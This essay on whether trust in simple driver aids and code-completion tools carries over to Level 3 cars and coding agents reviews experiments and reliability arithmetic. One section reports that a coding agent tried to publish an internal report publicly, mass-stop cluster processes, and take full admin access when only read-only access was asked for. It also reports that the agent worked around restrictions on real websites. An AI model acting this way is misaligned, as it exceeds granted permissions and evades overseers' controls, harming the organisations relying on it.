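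It would not be surprising if distrust spread more easily than trust, because errors are easier to notice than successes. A cruise control's good record consists mostly of drives on which nothing happened. In Ross's experiment, the more obvious an aid's error was, the less likely people were to accept its next correct advice. They accepted it 95 percent of the time after a miss but only 80 percent after a false alarm. This fits Tunstall and colleagues' finding that false alarms spread more distrust than misses. People who check a false alarm and find nothing wrong know the aid has failed, but they may never notice a miss.

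### From one AI to all AIs

Distrust can also spread between AI systems that people never use together. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got the blame for the delays. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and such assistants in general, were to do various wrong things.

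The sabotage raised the average rating for the chatbot itself from 2.63 to 4.53, and the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93. Suspicion of chatbot assistants in general therefore rose more than half as much as suspicion of the chatbot itself. Suspicion spread somewhat less to human assistants, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A second study, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still made people think worse of AIs when the story presented Ezal as an artificial assistant, but it did not make them think worse of humans when Ezal was a human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than they see one another. They also cite 13 earlier experiments on government welfare programmes, with over 3,000 participants, in which people generalized more from one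 AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's failure to other people.

Neither of their studies included an assistant that did something especially good, so they cannot show whether credit spreads as blame does. It may, since research on relations between groups of people has found that kindness from one member often improves opinions of the whole group. Their questions were also about morals, and the answers may not predict whether people will use an assistant. A user who thinks chatbots are capable of sabotage may still let one sort her email because she doesn't want to do it herself.

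A test closer to reliance would show people an algorithm that performs badly and then see whether they avoid others. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, set out a survey experiment of this kind, using several tasks that people do with help from algorithms. They propose that when one algorithm performs badly, people become less confident in what humans and AI can achieve together, which makes them less willing to use unrelated algorithms. This would explain how distrust spreads between systems that have different makers and functions. A good experience might likewise raise that confidence and make people more willing to use an unrelated system, but the experiment concerns poor performance.

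### What decides which pattern appears

The earliest experiments found that people trusted each component of a system separately. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem failed now and then, and people lost trust in it but not in the other two.

Drawing on a 2020 review by Lopez and Pak, *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) offers two explanations for why later studies mostly found the opposite. One is that most of these studies put people under pressure, with time limits, a hard main task or a second task to do at the same time. Someone that busy may have no practical choice but to treat all the aids alike. The other is that the studies relied mostly on students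 who were new to the system and used it for less than an hour. Only three studies ran over several days, two of them by Lee and Moray, and these are among the few that found component-specific trust.

Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because distrust also spread in the four-gauge task, where people had nothing else to do. Appearance doesn't seem to determine whether trust spreads either. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes produced as much system-wide trust as identical ones. In their own smart-home experiment, giving each room its own voice did keep trust ratings separate, but people's use of the aids was the same with one voice as with four.

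That experiment also shows a weakness in the two categories. When a single voice controlled all four rooms and one room's lighting began to fail, trust in the other three rooms rose by 18 to 23 points out of 100. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a change in one component affected opinions of the others. Yet a person with one level of trust for the whole system should have trusted the other rooms less. People may have trusted the working rooms more because they could compare them with the failing one. Their trust in the aids that never failed had started at only about 46 out of 100, so the rise also brought it closer to what those aids deserved. If "system-wide" covers any influence of one aid on another, however small and in either direction, it is not surprising that so many studies find it.

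Of these explanations, length of experience fits the evidence best, although several days of use also went with different tasks, and Lopez and colleagues note that nobody had tested its effect directly. It also makes sense in terms of the model. Suppose a person's general opinion of the group counts for as much as *k* observations of one aid, and she has seen that aid work *n* times. A reasonable weight for the group is then

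$$w = \frac{k}{n+k}.$$

If *k* is 10, the group's weight is one half after 10 observations and one tenth after 90. Several days in a simulated plant would supply enough observations of each subsystem for its own record to outweigh the group's. Readers of the oxygen-mask story had no observations of the flaps, so *n* was zero and all their beliefs about the flaps had to come from elsewhere. Their distrust spread several times as far as the distrust in Ross's experiment, where people could watch both aids.

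The owner of a new Level 3 car is in the same position as those readers on her first drive. Ross's weak result for robots therefore doesn't rule out a strong effect of experience with cruise control on her trust during that drive. To test for one, researchers would need to give people either a reliable or an unreliable simple aid for some weeks, then record how closely they watch an unfamiliar, more autonomous system before its first mistake.

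## Why a good record on a simple aid says little about an autonomous system

Suppose five good years with cruise control do make a driver trust her new Level 3 car more. The extra trust can hurt her only if the car fails in ways she did not encounter during those years, which is the third premise of the argument for concern. The table compares what typically happens when each of five systems makes an error.

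| System | What it can do | How an error shows itself | Who can see it first | Time to correct it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Brake and accelerate, within limits | The gap to the car ahead shrinks too fast | Driver, who is steering | Seconds | Only before a collision |
| Level 2 | Brake, accelerate and steer | The gap shrinks, or the car drifts out of its lane | Driver, if she is watching | Seconds or less | Only before a collision |
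| Level 3 | Do all the driving, under set conditions | A takeover request or, if the car misses the problem, a sudden swerve or crash | Car; driver may be looking elsewhere | What the request allows, or almost none without one | Only before a collision |
| Code completion | Suggest code | A wrong line on the screen, or a bug later | Programmer, if he reads it | As long as he likes before accepting | Yes, easily, until the code is in use |
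| Coding agent | Edit many files, run commands, reach other systems | A failed test, an odd change, or nothing until someone finds the damage | Agent, an automatic check, or whoever the damage affects | Hours for most edits, none for a command that runs at once | Edits usually; deletions and leaks often not |

More automation in a car mainly changes who is watching when an error happens. The worst possible outcome stays the same, because even the simplest aid can make a fatal error. A driver using cruise control has to steer, which keeps her eyes on the road most of the time. In a Level 3 car she may be reading, and if the car doesn't detect its own error, she may not notice it in time either. For a programmer, the worst possible outcome is also more serious with an agent than with a simple aid, because some of an agent's actions can't be undone.

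A few seconds can be too little time to react, even for a driver who is supposed to be watching. In *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka, 2019), people drove on a simulated motorway with cruise control for about an hour. For the first 40 minutes, the cruise control handled every car that cut in. At the end of the hour, a large trailer ahead braked hard and, 3.2 seconds later, swerved around a stopped vehicle that the cruise control could not handle. Five of the ten drivers with usable data hit the stopped vehicle, and one of them never braked. Drivers who reported more trust during the emergency braked later, though this may be partly because those who spotted the danger early became less trusting and braked sooner.

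### What a clean record covers

If a system fails with probability *p* at each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the failure rate were any higher, a record that clean would occur at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what one believed beforehand.

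The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation for a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, but not after a major software update or a move to another country.

Conditions can differ greatly even within one drive. Itoh's *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems* reports that conventional cruise control does not brake for stationary objects, because its laser radar can't distinguish the reflectors on a stopped car from those on a guardrail. Itoh had 12 people each make 70 simulated drives over four days, without telling them about this limit. In 60 of each person's drives, the car ahead slowed gently enough for the cruise control to handle. Those 60 successes put the failure rate below 5 percent only for situations where the car ahead slows gently.

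On the last drive, the car ahead changed lanes and exposed a stationary queue. The cruise control always failed with such queues, and one driver crashed. That driver had met two of them before, at lower speeds, but still expected the system to slow the car somewhat. Across the group, the car ahead also braked too hard for the cruise control in 84 drives, three of which ended in a crash. Itoh suggests that success in easy conditions makes people rely on the system in harder ones, which he calls a ripple effect. His evidence is that drivers who braked late in moderate conditions also tended to brake late the next time conditions were hard, but this could be because some drivers are more cautious than others.

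A clean record may also contain fewer tests of the machine than it seems to. Two of Itoh's drivers braked as soon as the car ahead slowed, so their uneventful drives were mostly evidence about their own braking. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a similar problem with automatic safety monitors. When a monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct what the car would have done if the monitor hadn't braked, which an ordinary driver has no way to do.

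Salako and Muhammad also show that a record of how many failures occurred, but not what kind, can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A programmer has that kind of record if he remembers only that his completion tool was wrong about one time in twenty.

Engineers have made the same mistake with much better records. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) examines the practice of treating a component as safe in a new product because it worked in an old one. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, and engineers tested it less because of its good record. But Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally, which produced a number that the old software could not convert. The main and backup computers both crashed, the autopilot read their error messages as position data, and the first flight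 failed. Even if the unit had worked on all 116 Ariane 4 flights, including those after the accident, the upper bound on its chance of failure would have been about 2.6 percent per flight, and that bound would have applied only to Ariane 4's flight path.

Conditions can also change because users get better at using a machine. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. On Schäbe and Braband's rough assumptions, clinics had given about 50,000 treatments before the first incident, enough to estimate a failure rate below 1 in 16,000. The next 50,000 or so included six overdoses, or about 1 in 8,000. A programmer who moves an agent from small tasks to large ones likewise changes the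 conditions under which he built up its record.

### Many steps without a check

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks. If it errs in a share *e* of its steps, and the errors are independent, it completes *k* steps without error with probability $(1-e)^k$. For an agent that errs once in 100 steps,

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61,$$

so it completes 50 unchecked steps without error about 60 percent of the time. For 200 steps, the figure is 13 percent. To complete 50 steps cleanly 95 percent of the time, it could err only about once in 1,000 steps.

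Even a long record with completion is less reassuring when an agent's tasks take many steps. A programmer who has had 300 completions in a row without an error can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100. If each step by an agent were as hard as a completion, the agent could still make errors in up to about 40 percent of 50-step tasks. The programmer would need around 3,000 completions without an error to lower that limit to 5 percent.

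Errors are often correlated, for instance because the agent has misunderstood the whole task. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten, makes errors in 10 percent of that task's steps, and makes none in the other nine tasks. It errs once in 100 steps on average, but it completes 90 percent of 50-step tasks without error, compared with 60 percent if its errors were independent. The misunderstood tasks contain about five errors each.

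When an agent's errors are correlated, it looks better on most days, but a clean record is less informative. After 20 clean tasks of 50 steps each, a programmer might count 1,000 successful steps and put the error rate below 0.3 percent per step. If errors cluster within tasks, he has effectively run only 20 tests, and can conclude only that the agent fails on fewer than 15 percent of tasks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats the independence of a program's runs as a central question for this kind of inference.

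Self-correction helps more directly. If the agent finds and repairs four out of five of its errors before they matter, an error rate of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 500, and it completes 90 percent of 50-step tasks. But it can repair only errors that it notices and that are still reversible. A failed test is easy to notice, but if the agent has misread the request, the tests it writes may contain the same misreading, so it will probably miss many of the errors that come in clusters. It also cannot take back a file it has already published.

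### Actions that a completion tool cannot take

An agent corrects itself partly by trying another way when something fails, and this can cause harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases from the AI company's own use of its coding agent, which runs on a model called Claude. In one, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

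In another case, during a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs run together on a computing cluster. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the remaining case, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

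An automatic check blocked all three actions before they took effect, so the cases are evidence only of what an agent may attempt. Anthropic used the cases to promote the check and did not say how often such attempts occur.

An agent may take a dangerous step in the middle of a task even when its code is good. The report that Claude nearly published, for example, may have had no errors. A programmer who has spent years judging whether suggestions are correct has had little practice asking where a file is going or how much access a role grants. He may also miss such a step when the agent asks for permission, as a later section discusses.

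Anthropic grades the severity of an agent's actions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a database that a live product depends on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Its researchers had a model grade coding sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged. Between 2.4 and 6.3 percent of these sessions, depending on how the agent got approval for its actions, contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for. Such harm happens outside the laboratory, though presumably in a much smaller share of ordinary sessions.

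The same tendency appeared on the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions, with minimal impact, that Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were cases of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A completion tool cannot do this, because it takes no action of its own once the programmer rejects a suggestion.

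### When an old record is informative

A system that can fail in new ways is not necessarily worse overall. An agent may run on a much stronger model than the completion tool did, and a Level 3 car may have better sensors than an old cruise control and respond faster than its owner. If so, high trust could still be well calibrated.

A system that fails less often can also waste more time on average. Suppose a completion tool is wrong once in 20 uses and each error wastes five seconds. The average loss is a quarter of a second per use. If an agent causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, and each disaster takes 200 hours to repair, the average loss is 72 seconds per task. Although the agent fails 500 times less often, it wastes almost 300 times as much time per use. If it saves an hour per task, it is still well worth using, but the programmer has a much stronger reason to check its riskiest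 actions than to check a completion.

The old record can provide some evidence about the new system when the two share a maker or components. A careful company may build both well, and one language model may power both the completion tool and the agent. Such links raise the correlation *r* in the earlier formula for reasonable carry-over. Schäbe and Braband set stricter conditions for relying on an old record in a safety argument. The component must be very similar, and people must have used it in a similar environment, been able to observe its failures, and recorded all of them. Even a bug fix usually makes it a different component. By that standard, a programmer's record with a completion tool may go out of date whenever the maker replaces the model behind it.

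Part of a record can transfer under favourable conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They assume that an assessor is 90 percent sure that the new season is at least as safe as the old one. If the car has handled 200 summer traffic situations without failure and has no winter record, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 situations. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises that minimum to about 89.9 percent. In this example, the 1,000 winter situations increase confidence about as much as 120 more summer ones would, and further winter driving adds less and less.

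These figures are cautious because the method assumes the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs. But the car and its software stay the same in the example, and the new conditions are probably easier. Moving from cruise control to a Level 3 car changes the system and gives it a harder job, so the example offers no reason to give cruise control's record even that much weight. For changed systems, *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends starting from the old reliability and having experts estimate how much each change will affect it. An engineer who knows which parts are new might do this well, but car buyers rarely know that.

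When two systems share components, a bad record is also more informative than a good one. If a Level 3 car uses the same radar as the owner's old cruise control, and that radar often missed motorcycles, the new car will probably miss them too unless another sensor detects them. If the radar never missed anything, the owner has some reason to expect the new car to detect slower traffic ahead, but no evidence about how well it steers.

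## Evidence of carry-over from simple to advanced driver assistance

*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) describes a study in which 16 people whose own cars had adaptive cruise control drove a modified Volvo on a city highway in Gothenburg, Sweden, in September 2022. The car's Level 2 mode was Volvo's real system. A driver hidden in the back seat simulated the Level 3 mode by taking control whenever a participant switched it on.

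Participants could use Level 2 at any time. Level 3 was available for only about eight minutes in each direction, and the car announced when they could use it. Before the 45-minute drive, the researchers explained that drivers had to supervise Level 2 constantly but could attend to other things in Level 3 until a takeover request.

The researchers then looked for errors in the video recordings. They used participants' comments during the drive and in interviews afterwards to assign each error one main cause.

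| Kind of error | Misunderstood purpose of the system | Experience with own car | Expectations from media and other people | Misplaced trust in a situation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unnecessary action | 2 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 37 |
| Mode confusion | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Failure to take a required action | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All errors | 28 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 64 |

By this count, 13 of the drivers' 64 errors, or about a fifth, came from experience with their own cars. Novakazi and colleagues suggest that people who can switch on cruise control almost anywhere expected the same of Level 3, so they kept trying to activate it where it was unavailable.

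That is carry-over, but not clearly of trust. A driver who presses the button in the wrong place is mistaken about when the system is available, and may have no opinion of how well it drives. The researchers attributed other errors to misplaced trust, and one driver said of the automation, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere." Those errors are closer to the original worry, but the researchers did not trace them to cruise control.

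The only case of mode confusion in the own-car column came from a driver who assumed they could intervene in Level 3 at any time, as with cruise control. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), a companion paper on the same drives, explains that participants were supposed to leave Level 3 only by pressing two buttons, not by braking or steering. That rule made sense with a hidden driver at the controls, but in an ordinary car the habit of braking when something looks wrong is worth keeping.

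### How much the Gothenburg drives can show

The study had no comparison group of drivers who had never used cruise control. If such drivers also tried to switch on Level 3 in the wrong places, experience with cruise control would not explain the errors. Without that comparison, the attribution depends on how the researchers interpreted remarks such as one driver's comment that the Level 2 system's cruise control worked "like any other car". The researchers agreed closely when they sorted the interview material, but this shows only that they applied their categories consistently. They also had to choose one cause for each error, although they say the causes overlap.

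Five of the 16 drivers made all 37 wrong actions. With so few drivers, the share of similar drivers who would make such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 56 percent. The 12 wrong actions that the researchers traced to drivers' experience with their own cars came from at most five people, and one person pressing the same button repeatedly could account for many of them.

Each participant in the study used one display on the way out and another on the way back, in varying order. The older display had caused misunderstandings in an earlier study, and the researchers had designed the newer one to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Drivers made 19 wrong actions with the older display and 18 with the newer one. Mode confusion occurred 10 times with the older display and 15 times with the newer one. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't by itself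 correct what drivers already believe. They may be right, but the similar numbers of wrong actions could also mean that the same five people made the same mistakes in both halves of one short drive.

More time with the car might have corrected some of these beliefs, but Novakazi and colleagues doubt that time alone would be enough. They cite an earlier seven-month study of people with new cars that had Level 1 and Level 2 systems. In that study, drivers' preconceptions still shaped how they understood and used the systems.

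### Drivers who kept supervising

Several participants were more careful than Level 3 required. They kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and one said, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time."

Caution of this kind can also cause errors. In the two cases where a driver failed to take a required action, the car had issued a takeover request. The drivers adjusted their grip on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons, because they thought the warning was about the position of their hands, as it would have been in the Level 2 mode. They applied a rule from the simpler mode to the more advanced one, and so did not take control.

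Novakazi and colleagues attribute drivers' continued supervision to confusion about what Level 3 was for, and partly to beliefs about legal responsibility. They do not attribute it to experience with cruise control, but cruise control trains people to supervise, so that experience could also explain the behaviour.

Trust in a Level 3 system could also come from ordinary driving. *How driving experience affect trust in automation* reports that more experienced drivers said they trusted the system more but still paid more attention to the road and instruments than to a phone. Novices trusted it less but stopped monitoring more often. If this is typical, a long-time driver may bring too much trust to a Level 3 car and still be watching when it makes a mistake, at least at first.

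A small study with expert drivers found similar behaviour. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) put eight Dutch driving assessors in a simulated Level 3 car in real traffic jams. The assessors generally stayed attentive, even though the researchers had told them they could take their eyes off the road. However, they are not typical drivers, they used the system only briefly, and they had to describe their observations aloud, which is difficult without looking at the traffic.

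### Drivers with and without Level 2 experience

*Enhancing Trust in Automated Driving* (Nair, 2020), a master's thesis, compared people by their experience with Level 2 rather than cruise control. In a driving simulator, 34 participants rode through a town in a Level 3 car and could watch videos on a tablet during the drive. Sixteen had used Level 2 and 18 had not, though nearly all of the 18 had used some form of cruise control. In each of four stretches, a pedestrian unexpectedly crossed the road. The car gave a collision warning in one stretch, a notice that pedestrians were nearby in another, both in a third, and neither in the fourth.

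The two groups were almost identical in their general willingness to trust technology (3.86 and 3.83 out of 5), but drivers with Level 2 experience reported more confidence in the Level 3 car. They also gave it higher overall trust ratings, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The size of the difference depended on the equipment. These are the average trust ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6:

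| Support from the car | With Level 2 experience | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 3.17 | 3.37 |
| Pedestrian notice | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| Collision warning | 4.24 | 3.72 |
| Both | 4.56 | 3.62 |

Drivers with Level 2 experience (first column) trusted the Level 3 car slightly less than the others did when it had neither aid, so experience did not simply raise trust. Nair suggests that they missed support they were used to in their own cars. Their ratings varied by 1.39 points across the four conditions, compared with 0.63 points for the other group. Experience may therefore have improved the resolution of their trust, meaning how well it separates better systems from worse ones. Any improvement was imperfect, because the pedestrian notice raised their trust without measurably reducing collisions.

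The experienced drivers also had fewer collisions. This counts against the idea that familiarity with a simpler system makes people more dangerous in a more advanced one. But Nair could not randomly assign people to years of Level 2 driving, and those who choose such cars may differ from other drivers in skill or caution. With 34 participants, a few unusual drivers could also have affected the result.

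### How long a starting point lasts

Drivers usually choose their own cars, but experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding which system people experience first. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues (2017) did this in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, with 20 drivers in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. Each person made two half-hour drives, one with a more capable automated system and one with a less capable one, and the order varied between drivers.

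The more capable system handled roadworks, missing lane markings and a sharp curve by itself, while the less capable one prompted the driver to take over ten seconds before each. Both systems prompted the driver to take over when the car approached a slow vehicle, but the more capable one gave ten seconds' notice and the less capable one gave five. Neither failed without warning. Participants answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove, and rated their comfort from time to time.

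The order of the drives had no significant effect on how comfort developed. Some people were comfortable from the beginning, and others grew comfortable gradually. Only one person had a sustained drop in comfort, near the end of a first drive with the less capable system.

This is weak evidence against carry-over. With about ten people in each order, a simple comparison would miss a large difference (0.9 standard deviations) about half the time. It is also unclear whether the two systems gave people different attitudes to carry over, because participants' comfort, when they looked back on each drive, did not differ significantly between the more and the less capable system. Both systems were versions of Level 3, so nobody moved from a simple aid to an advanced one, and comfort is only a rough substitute for trust. However, *Trust in automated driving systems*, from the Technical University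 of Munich, reports a review that found that trust depends on the sequence and perceived quality of use, not just its duration.

The first system can affect trust in the second only if it changes people's trust. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) used extreme experiences to ensure such a change, although with only one kind of car. They showed 42 students short simulated videos of a Level 3 car in traffic. Half of the students first saw ten videos in which the car handled every situation, and the other half saw ten in which it failed. Everyone then watched 20 more videos, and the car failed in one, four or six of them, depending on the session.

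Students' stated trust recovered quickly from this start. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged less than 2 after the ten failures but rose to between 3.3 and 3.9 within the next few videos. After the ten successes it was above 5, and it soon fell to about 4.4 in the sessions where the car failed four or six times. Over the 20 videos as a whole, trust ratings depended on how often the car failed and not significantly on what students had seen first. However, the rating combined six questions, and answers to the most direct one, whether students trusted the automation in this situation, still differed between the groups.

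The students' choices changed less. Each video paused before the outcome, and students said whether they would take over. They could then change their answer. Students who had started with ten successes more often made a first choice that matched what the car could do, and they changed their answers less often. The car coped in at least 14 of the 20 videos, so always letting it drive would have been the right choice at least 70 percent of the time. Their higher score therefore probably reflects a greater willingness to let the car drive, not better judgment. How often the car failed had no significant effect on either measure.

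If drivers behave in the same way, a questionnaire could miss much of the carry-over. A driver might say after one bad experience that she no longer trusts her new car, yet still let it continue when a more suspicious driver would take over. But the students only answered questions about videos, and each session began with a fresh set of ten successes or failures, so their first impression was only minutes old. Timing may also explain part of the contrast, because students rated their trust just after seeing the car succeed or fail, but chose whether to take over before they knew the outcome.

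*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* found a similar recovery in stated trust.

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reports that changing participants' beliefs about the risks of automated cars before a drive affected their initial trust but had no significant direct effect once they had experienced the car's performance.

### When the more advanced system needs more attention

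Tesla owners have made something like the move from simple to advanced driver assistance on real roads. Autopilot steers and controls speed, mainly on highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta extended this to city streets, where it could make turns and follow a route. Both were Level 2 systems, so the driver had to supervise at all times. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla users in the first half of 2022. About four-fifths had both systems. On average, participants had used Autopilot for more than two years and FSD Beta for about eight months.

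If trust in Autopilot had simply carried over, these drivers should have relaxed with FSD Beta too. Mostly they described the opposite.

| What drivers described | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Taking their eyes off the road through complacency | 46 | 0 |
| Driving hands-free | 21 | 2 |
| Less mental or physical work | 73 | 0 |
| More mental or physical work | 0 | 25 |
| Less stress | 33 | 0 |
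| More stress | 0 | 19 |

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with drivers who used Autopilot and FSD Beta. One driver had gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up, and another had taken over from FSD Beta 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Drivers switched FSD Beta off because it steered erratically, ran red lights or moved into bus and bicycle lanes, among other reasons. A driver who sees such errors every few minutes is unlikely to keep believing that FSD Beta is as dependable as Autopilot.

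The interviews do not show what these drivers expected on their first trip with FSD Beta. Some may have started with too much trust and quickly lost it. Drivers also had reasons for caution besides the system's errors. Tesla had told users that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", and had chosen many of them for their high safety scores. City streets also demand more attention than highways. The participants were enthusiasts recruited through online forums, and the counts include only what they chose to mention, so they do not measure how common each behaviour was.

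Two of the drivers did describe inattention while using what they called FSD. One nodded off on long, empty highways, and another was so distracted that he mistook his own exit for a fault in the system. Nordhoff and colleagues list both accounts under Autopilot, so it is uncertain which software was driving. But the accounts suggest that thinking of the system as FSD did not keep drivers alert when the road was easy and the car made no obvious mistakes.

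Even visible errors do not always lower trust. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), another study of Tesla users, found that some still trusted the car after it braked in ways they did not want. Good earlier experiences and the ease of taking over helped explain this. A driver who has easily corrected a mistake may conclude that mistakes are not dangerous, which could prove wrong when one happens too fast to correct.

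### What happens as errors become rarer

The FSD Beta that these drivers described was an early test version. Users of a more reliable system see fewer signs that their expectations are too high. A driver who has to intervene 43 times in 11 miles learns this almost at once. If a system requires intervention once in 10,000 miles, about 90 percent of drivers will cover their first 1,000 miles without seeing an error.

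They would learn little from those 1,000 miles about how rare errors are. By the rule from the previous section, 1,000 miles without an error gives a 95 percent upper bound of about one error in 333 miles. That isn't enough to distinguish a system that fails every 1,000 miles from one that fails every 100,000. A driver with an opinion about this must have formed it from something else, such as the car's reputation or her experience with an older system. Carry-over could therefore matter more with a good system than with a bad one, because experience with the good system does less to correct it.

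Whether rarer errors make driving safer depends also on how many of them drivers catch. Write *e* for the number of errors per mile that need intervention and *m* for the share that the driver misses. The rate of uncaught errors is

$$u = e\,m.$$

Suppose a system errs once every 10 miles and its alert driver misses one error in 1,000, so one error goes uncaught every 10,000 miles. If a later version errs once every 1,000 miles but the driver misses one error in 10, the rate of uncaught errors is the same. If she misses only one in 100, that rate falls to a tenth. These numbers are invented, and a driver's miss rate can rise because of complacency with the new system as well as trust carried over from an old one.

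The Tesla interviews can't establish how *m* changes, because people used Autopilot and FSD Beta in different places and the two systems also failed at different rates. A better test would follow the same drivers on the same roads as the software improved, and record where they looked before each error. It would also need to include people who had never used Autopilot, to separate the effect of earlier experience with Autopilot from the effect of the new system's improving record.

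### Owners' confidence in driverless cars

Surveys can reach many more people than simulator studies, but they have trouble separating the effects of experience from the reasons people sought it. *People are still wary of self-driving cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) describes a 2017 survey by the consulting firm AlixPartners, in which 49 percent of those who had used features such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping or automatic braking were confident in fully driverless cars, compared with 28 percent of those who had not. Mark Wakefield, a managing director at the firm, took this to mean that experience makes people more confident.

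The same figures could arise if experience had no effect at all. Suppose that 70 percent of technology enthusiasts are confident in driverless cars and 20 percent of other people are, whatever they have driven. If enthusiasts make up 58 percent of those who have used the features and 16 percent of those who have not, the survey will find confidence rates of

$$0.58 \times 70 + 0.42 \times 20 = 49 \text{ percent}$$

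among users and

$$0.16 \times 70 + 0.84 \times 20 = 28 \text{ percent}$$

among everyone else. Only 18 percent of the people in the survey had used such features, so it is plausible that this group contained an unusual number of enthusiasts. Income could have a similar effect, because the features were more common in expensive cars.

Driver assistance has since become much more common, so its users should be less unusual. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,466 American drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. Most of the cars that respondents had recently rented or borrowed came with adaptive cruise control and lane centering, which steers to keep the car in its lane. Buyers of new and used cars reported similar use of these features and similar attitudes to them.

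That similarity does not rule out self-selection, because many buyers of used cars may have looked for cars that had the features. Renters would be a better comparison, since the rental company often decides which car a customer gets. Researchers could ask customers about driverless cars before and after the rental, and compare those who got adaptive cruise control with those who did not. A difference between the groups would be much better evidence that the feature itself changed their confidence.

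Even then, more confidence would not necessarily mean better knowledge. Mason and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which owners of cars with adaptive cruise control scored 52 percent on questions about how it works, while non-owners scored 47 percent. Both groups knew similarly little about its limitations. In the 2026 survey, fewer than one buyer in six recalled a seller explaining what the systems needed to work or when they might fail. If owners know so little about the limits of their cruise control, their experience with it is a poor basis for judging what a driverless car can do.

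## Complacency and product names as other explanations for driver overtrust

A driver can trust a Level 2 car too much without ever using cruise control. She may have relaxed after the car made no mistakes for weeks, or a name such as Autopilot may have made her overestimate what the car can do. She may also miss a hazard without trusting the car too much, because it is hard to keep watching a system that she almost never has to correct. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) notes that people struggle to stay vigilant over automation even for short periods, and that their minds wander when the task is monotonous.

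All these cases look alike in a video of a driver looking at her phone, but they differ in when the problem should appear and in which drivers.

| Explanation | On the first drive | After months of use |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a simpler aid | People who have used the simpler aid trust the car more than people who haven't | The gap narrows as the car builds up its own record |
| Complacency | No effect, because the car has no record yet | Drivers watch less as mistake-free miles add up, whatever they drove before |
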